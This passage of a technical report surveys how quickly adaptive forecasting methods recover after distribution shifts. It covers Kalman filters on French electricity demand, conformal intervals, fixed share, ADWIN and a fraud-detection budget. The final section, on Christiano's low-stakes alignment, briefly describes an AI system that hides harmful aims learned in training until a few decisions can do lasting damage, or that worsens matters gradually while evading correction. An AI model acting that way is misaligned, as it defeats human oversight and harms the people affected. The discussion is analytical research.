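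|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM without adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% | 198 |
| Forgetting factor | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% | 121 |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% | 184 |
| Static filter with break | 1.38% | 2.79% | 1.59% | 55 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% | 108 |
| Dynamic filter with break | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% | 65 |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | 1.39% | 4.11% | 6.09% | 333 |
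| Weighted mixture of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% | 50 |

The static filter hardly improved on the GAM in the first month, as expected, because years of data had reduced its gain to almost nothing. Adding the break cut the filter's error from 4.81% to 2.79%. In that first month, knowing the date of the change helped more than a well-tuned drift rate.

The static filter with a break accumulated less excess error than the dynamic one (55 versus 65), but only because it was less accurate before the lockdown and so had less accuracy to regain. Their actual errors over the 84 days were almost identical, averaging 2.03% for both.

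Whether a system appears to have recovered also depends on the unit of error. For the dynamic filter with a break, the percentage error in the last period was still above its earlier level, but the root mean square error was 854 megawatts, down from 979 before the lockdown. Demand was lower in the spring than in the preceding winter months, so the same percentage error amounted to fewer megawatts.

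The Italian data show how much the results depend on when one measures. Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers adjusted the French model by the changes they saw in Italy. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model had an error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 for the unadapted model. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and using the Italian adjustment became worse than using none.

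Obst and colleagues ran these tests afterwards on recorded data. They set the date of the break by hand and used measured temperatures, whereas a live system would have only forecasts. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but they chose to start the first period on the 16th because people's behaviour had already changed. Their last period includes the end of the lockdown on 11 May, so it mixes recovery from one change with the effects of another.

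Later studies have tested adaptive forecasts on further changes in French demand. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) uses weather forecasts as inputs, as a live system must, and covers January 2023 to May 2024. That period includes a winter when the public was asked to save energy, a change with no clear starting date. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) compares adaptive methods during the energy crisis and reports computing times. Tuning a dynamic Kalman filter took 48 minutes, much less than the several days needed to collect new data.

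*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) also covers the 2020 lockdown, but treats its 56 days as a single period. Averaging over a longer period makes the initial failure look smaller. In the study by Obst and colleagues, the dynamic filter's error was 3.7% for the first month, but would have been 2.5% if averaged over all 84 days. The 2026 study is also a controlled benchmark with measured temperatures, not a live deployment.

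*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) may be the closest recent work to a live deployment. It follows industry practice by first forecasting French electricity demand 24 hours ahead, then correcting the forecast with the latest available reading. Electricity suppliers mainly need the day-ahead forecast, while the grid operator also needs forecasts for the next few minutes or hours. After a sudden change, the latest reading can improve a forecast for the next half-hour almost at once, but a forecast already issued for the next day stays wrong until someone revises it. The same system can therefore have a different recovery time for each user.

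## What recovery speed can be guaranteed in deployment?

A recovery time measured in one crisis, such as the French lockdown, doesn't show how long the next recovery will take. The theorems on filters limit future errors, but only if the model is correct or, as with the ε/(1 − C) bound, there is a known limit on how wrong it is. Several methods give guarantees without any model of the world, but most of them limit only the average error over many predictions, and a system can keep that average low while holding a wrong belief.

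### Keeping the miss rate on target

A forecaster can give an interval meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, instead of a single number. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from past errors. If 10% of recent forecasts of electricity demand were off by more than 900 megawatts, the next interval is the forecast plus or minus 900 megawatts. Such intervals miss about 10% of outcomes if the order of the data carries no information, but a distribution shift breaks that condition.

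Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every outcome. Let a be the share of recent errors that would fall outside the interval, so that a smaller a means a wider interval. For a target miss rate of 0.1, the update is

a ← a + η · (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A miss lowers a by 0.9η, and it takes nine hits to raise it again by the same amount. If a drops below 0, the interval covers every possible value, and if a exceeds 1, the interval is empty.

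The proof has two steps. First, a can never move more than η outside the range from 0 to 1, because an interval that covers everything can't miss and an empty one can't hit. Second, the updates over T predictions add up to η times the difference between 0.1T and the number of misses. Since a can only change by a limited amount in total, this difference is limited too. Dividing by T gives

|miss rate − 0.1| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + η) / (η · T)

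where a₁ is the starting value of a. The argument makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so the bound would hold even if an opponent chose them.

The table gives the consequences for a₁ = 0.1. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments.

| | η = 0.005 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions until the bound reaches 0.01 | 18,100 | 1,900 |
| The same for a period that starts at any later moment | 20,200 | 2,200 |
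| Most misses possible above the 10% allowance, from the start | 21 | 3 |
| Misses in a row before the interval covers everything | 23 | 3 |
| Random variation of the true miss rate in a stable world (standard deviation) | 0.015 | 0.047 |

The second row matters most after a shift, because a may then have any value in its range. The third row shows that most of the 18,100 predictions are needed to rule out too few misses rather than too many. Starting from a = 0.1, the method can exceed its allowance by at most 21 misses, so the miss rate is at most 0.11 after 2,100 predictions. But a long easy period can push a towards 1, and a shift at that point could cause about 200 surplus misses.

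Recovery is usually much faster than the bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès calculate how a moves on average in a simple case where the miss rate changes linearly with a on either side of a's correct value. Suppose a shift lowers the correct value of a from 0.1 to 0.05, which raises the miss rate to about 0.147. Their formula puts the miss rate within 0.01 of the target after about 330 predictions with η = 0.005 and about 33 with η = 0.05.

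The larger step makes the intervals vary more. When the world isn't changing and η = 0.05, the chance of a miss often drifts to 0.05 or 0.15, and three misses in a row produce a useless interval. Gibbs and Candès find that, in a model where the world changes at random, the best step size grows with the square root of the typical change in the correct a. Like a forgetting factor, it therefore depends on how fast the world changes.

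Researchers tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. On the four stocks where fixed intervals failed most clearly, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive intervals kept their average miss rate over 500 trading days near 10%. The miss rate varied far more when the researchers measured error without dividing it by the predicted volatility.

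The guarantee covers how often the interval misses, not the forecast itself, so after a shift a model could keep its outdated belief forever while the interval widened to make up for it. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, point out that a trivial method can also meet the bound without using any data. If it gives an interval covering every possible outcome nine times and an empty interval the tenth time, it misses exactly 10% of outcomes.

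### What each switch costs

Regret, the measure used for bandit problems, also depends on the quality of the forecasts. Here it is a learner's total loss minus that of a comparator, such as the best of several forecasting rules. If the comparator can change rules over time, the learner must follow those changes to keep its regret low.

The standard method is fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert*. It combines the forecasts of N rules, called experts, by giving each a weight. After each outcome, it does two things:

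1. It multiplies each expert's weight by the probability which that expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to add up to one.
2. It takes a share q of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the others.

If one expert always forecasts heads with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, this is exactly the coin filter with switch probability q. But the regret guarantee doesn't require the coin to switch at random or the flips to be independent.

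The cost of a switch follows from the weight of the expert that is best after it. Measure loss by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. In the first step, the logarithm of an expert's weight then rises by exactly the amount by which the learner's loss exceeds the expert's. However badly the expert did before the switch, the second step has left it with a weight of at least q/(N − 1). Its weight can't exceed 1, so the learner can lose at most log((N − 1)/q) more than the expert while the weight climbs. Each later sharing step takes at most a fraction q of the weight, which the learner may have to win back. Over ℓ observations after the switch,

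excess loss ≤ log((N − 1)/q) + (ℓ − 1) · log(1/(1 − q))

For the coin with q = 0.01, this is 4.6 nats for the switch plus 0.01 nats for each later flip, or 5.6 nats over 100 flips. The switch term is almost exactly equal to the cap on the filter's log-odds. With a pool of a million experts it would be 18.4 nats, so it grows only slowly with the size of the pool.

Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) prove in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that this bound is exactly the worst case for any stretch that starts after the first observation. They also prove that for every other method, some sequence of switching rates gives fixed share a worst case that is at least as good. Letting the rate fall gradually over time removes the need to guess it in advance. With N experts, the excess loss is then at most log N + log t on every stretch that ends at observation t, or 9.9 nats when N = 2 and t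 = 10,000.

Hazan and Seshadhri's method starts a new learner at every step and weights all of them by their success, much as Adams and MacKay's method weights run lengths. Adamskiy and colleagues show that it makes the same forecasts as fixed share, despite looking quite different, when it uses the standard learner for a fixed pool of experts.

A limit on excess loss gives only a loose limit on recovery time. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.25 after the switch, a forecast of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.13 nats of excess loss per flip on average. The bound therefore allows the learner to make such forecasts on up to 43 of the next 100 flips on average, though it actually does so on about 7. The bound also allows these forecasts to come at any point in the 100 flips. If the new chance of heads is 0.1, which neither expert forecasts, the bound only guarantees that the learner does about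 as well as the expert that forecasts 0.25.

### Guarantees over short windows

An adaptive interval with a fixed step size may react too slowly to a large shift or vary too much in a calm period. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run eight copies of their method with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and weight them by recent success. A sharing step like the one in fixed share keeps every copy's weight above zero.

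A test of the new method used simulated data whose average jumped up and down by small amounts, then large ones, then small ones again. An earlier method, AgACI, chose its step size based on how well each option had performed over the whole history. It was slow to choose a larger step when the jumps grew, and never went back to a smaller one when they shrank. The new method adapted to both changes.

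The method's guarantee covers every window of a length the user chooses (500 predictions in the experiments). Within a window, two terms limit its average excess loss over the best changing value of a. One shrinks roughly with the square root of the window's length, and the other grows with the total change in the correct a. Turning this into a limit on the miss rate requires further assumptions about the data. The long-run miss rate is also no longer exactly 10%, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples.

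Bhatnagar and colleagues extend the regret guarantee to all window lengths at once. Their method is strongly adaptive, which means that it limits the regret on every window of every length. It starts new copies all the time and gives each a limited life, so that some copies have seen only recent data. For any window of k steps in a stream of T, its excess loss is at most

15 · D · √(k · (log T + 1))

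where D is the largest possible half-width. For short windows this is no restriction at all. One step can cost at most 0.9D, so 20 steps can cost at most 18D, while for T = 120 the bound is 161D. In a stream of 10,000 steps, the bound excludes nothing until the window is longer than about 2,800.

The method did better in tests than this suggests. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran it on 4,227 daily time series, with forecasts from a tree-based model. In each 120-step test, they found the 20-step window where the share of outcomes outside the interval was furthest from the intended 10%. That share averaged about 31% with their method, or about 6 outcomes in 20 instead of 2, compared with 57% for ordinary conformal prediction. Chance explains much of the excess over 10%, because independent misses at a steady 10% would typically also produce a window with four or five of them.

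*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proves that, when data may change in any way, a method that keeps its average interval width within a fixed factor of the best constant width must sometimes miss more often than its target. The factor by which it exceeds the target depends on how short the intervals have to be.

### Dropping old data with limited error

None of these methods announces a change. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does, and it doesn't need to know the distributions before or after. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let it keep a window of recent observations between 0 and 1 and compare the averages of an older part and a newer part, for every possible split. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN drops the older part. In the basic version, the threshold is

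√( log(4n/δ) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 )

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum and δ is a number chosen in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà prove two things for independent observations. If the true average hasn't changed within the window, the chance that ADWIN shortens it at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold, ADWIN drops the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

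Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.75 for 1,000 flips and with probability 0.25 after that, and δ is 0.001. The second guarantee takes effect 140 flips after the change. ADWIN drops the old data after 32 flips along the average path. The best detector with about as many false alarms needs fewer than 10 flips, but it must be given both probabilities.

False alarms are a bigger problem than missed changes for most detectors used in practice. According to Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023), current methods miss few changes but often report changes that haven't happened. Each false alarm makes the learner discard good data and start over.

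### Recovery time without labels

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly bound the recovery time of a learned system. They study test-time adaptation, in which a classifier adjusts its weights without labels, using a substitute signal such as its own confidence. They define recovery time much as this report does, as the first step from which the probability that the excess error exceeds a tolerance ε stays at or below δ.

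They prove a lower limit for any method that learns from noisy gradients of the substitute signal, and an upper limit for plain gradient descent. When the signal is well aligned with the true error, both are proportional to

c / (B · s² · ε)

apart from a logarithmic factor in the upper limit. B is the number of inputs per step, and s measures how strongly the substitute gradient points in the direction that reduces the true error. The factor c corrects for similarity between successive inputs, such as neighbouring frames of a video. Halving s therefore makes recovery take four times as long. If the dependence between inputs falls to a quarter with each step, c is 5, and a batch of 200 inputs is worth only 40 independent ones. The formulas omit constants, so they don't give a number of steps for any particular system.

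A one-dimensional simulation checked the predicted effects of s and B. Tent, which makes a classifier's predictions more confident, was also tested on three sets of distorted photographs. The signal was aligned with the true error on all three, and accuracy rose for all 15 types of distortion. When similar images arrived one after another, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed.

Under this guarantee, a classifier can count as recovered and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure excess error against the best model that the substitute signal can lead to near the original weights, and that model may be wrong. Their theorems also don't establish their claim that no method can guarantee recovery when the signal is too misleading. The condition they give ensures that gradient descent works, but their lower limit stays finite when the condition fails.

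Their bound can be extended to a stream with several shifts. If a system needs at most τ steps to recover from each of K shifts, then the share of steps on which it exceeds the tolerance is at most

δ + (K + 1) · τ / T

With nine shifts in 10,000 steps, a recovery time of 50 steps and δ = 0.05, this is 10%. Slow drift between the shifts raises the smallest tolerance for which the result holds. Like Zhang and Zheng's bound for agents whose dynamics switch, the theorem applies to an idealised version of the methods used in practice.

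### A recovery budget

When developers correct a system only by releasing a new version, its recovery time is the sum of several delays, including learning time.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 card payments a day for fraud, and its model misjudges 1% of them. Criminals change their methods, and the error rate doubles to 2%. The company learns whether a payment was fraudulent after 45 days, when customers have had time to complain. Each payment made after the change provides an average of 0.0039 nats of evidence for it. If the company accepts one false alarm a year, the detection limit is about 3,300 payments. Retraining requires 20,000 labelled payments from after the change and one day of computing. Testing and release take five days.

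In the faster procedure, shown in the second column of figures, investigators check 500 random payments a day and report within two days. The company adjusts only the model's alarm threshold, for which 2,000 labels are enough.

| Part of the delay | Customer complaints, full retraining (days) | Investigators, new threshold (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first labels | 45 | 2 |
| Detecting the change | 3.3 | 6.2 |
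| Collecting the remaining labels | 16.7 | 0 |
| Computing | 1 | 1 |
| Testing and release | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 71 | 14.2 |

Waiting for labels takes almost two thirds of the first total. A better detector would save no time, because the company needs 20 days' worth of labels in any case. In the faster procedure, detection is the longest part, so a better detector or more investigators would save time. A new threshold may not bring the error rate back to 1%, but it can limit the damage while the company collects data for full retraining.

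These totals are estimates, not guarantees, because the detection limit is an average and a release can fail its tests. To promise a recovery time, the company would have to add up the longest delay it will accept for each part.

Late labels also weaken the model-free guarantees. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem in 2021. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) covers forecasts made h steps ahead, and its limit on surplus misses includes h as a term. If outcomes arrived 45,000 predictions late, a limit of this kind would allow at least 45,000 surplus misses.

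### When an average is not enough

No method can guarantee recovery from a change that doesn't affect the data it observes. For example, an agent that never retries an option can't learn that the option has improved. Similarly, a bank that refuses loans to people who have since become reliable borrowers doesn't see that they would now repay. Adaptive intervals wouldn't reveal the change, because their miss rate on the loans the bank does make can stay exactly on target.

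A bound on the average error rate also doesn't limit when errors happen or how much harm each one does. Adaptive intervals with η = 0.005 can miss 23 times in a row right after a shift without violating their guarantee. Those misses would waste some stock in a shop's sales forecasts, but when predicting the distance between a car and a pedestrian, even the first miss may be fatal.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this difference to divide up the problem of making AI systems safe. In his post *low stakes alignment*, he considers a setting where serious harm can only come from many decisions together. Developers then don't need a system that handles every shift correctly immediately. They can keep collecting data and retraining, because the system will catch up before it has made enough decisions to cause a disaster. The note *low vs high stakes alignment* adds two quantities,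 a lag of perhaps one to three months before new data enter the training set and a limit on the harm from any one action.

Whether the stakes are low therefore depends on the recovery time. Total harm before recovery is at most the number of decisions made in that time multiplied by the largest harm one decision can cause. In the fraud example, the company handles 71,000 payments in 71 days. If no payment exceeds $500, it can lose at most $35.5 million, and the roughly 710 additional errors account for at most $355,000 of that. The faster procedure would reduce both figures by 80%. A controller in a chemical plant may make far fewer decisions, but one valve error can cause damage that later training cannot undo.

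Christiano's assumption makes the problem easier to study, but he doesn't expect it to hold for all real systems. Some critics doubt how much solving the easier problem helps with the hard one. The easier problem leaves out the possibility that a system learns harmful aims during training and acts on them only when a few decisions are enough to do lasting damage.

Christiano also describes how things could go badly wrong even if every decision is low-stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, an AI system could still make matters worse a little at a time, in ways people don't understand. Retraining wouldn't stop this, because the people who label the new data would mark the harmful steps as correct.
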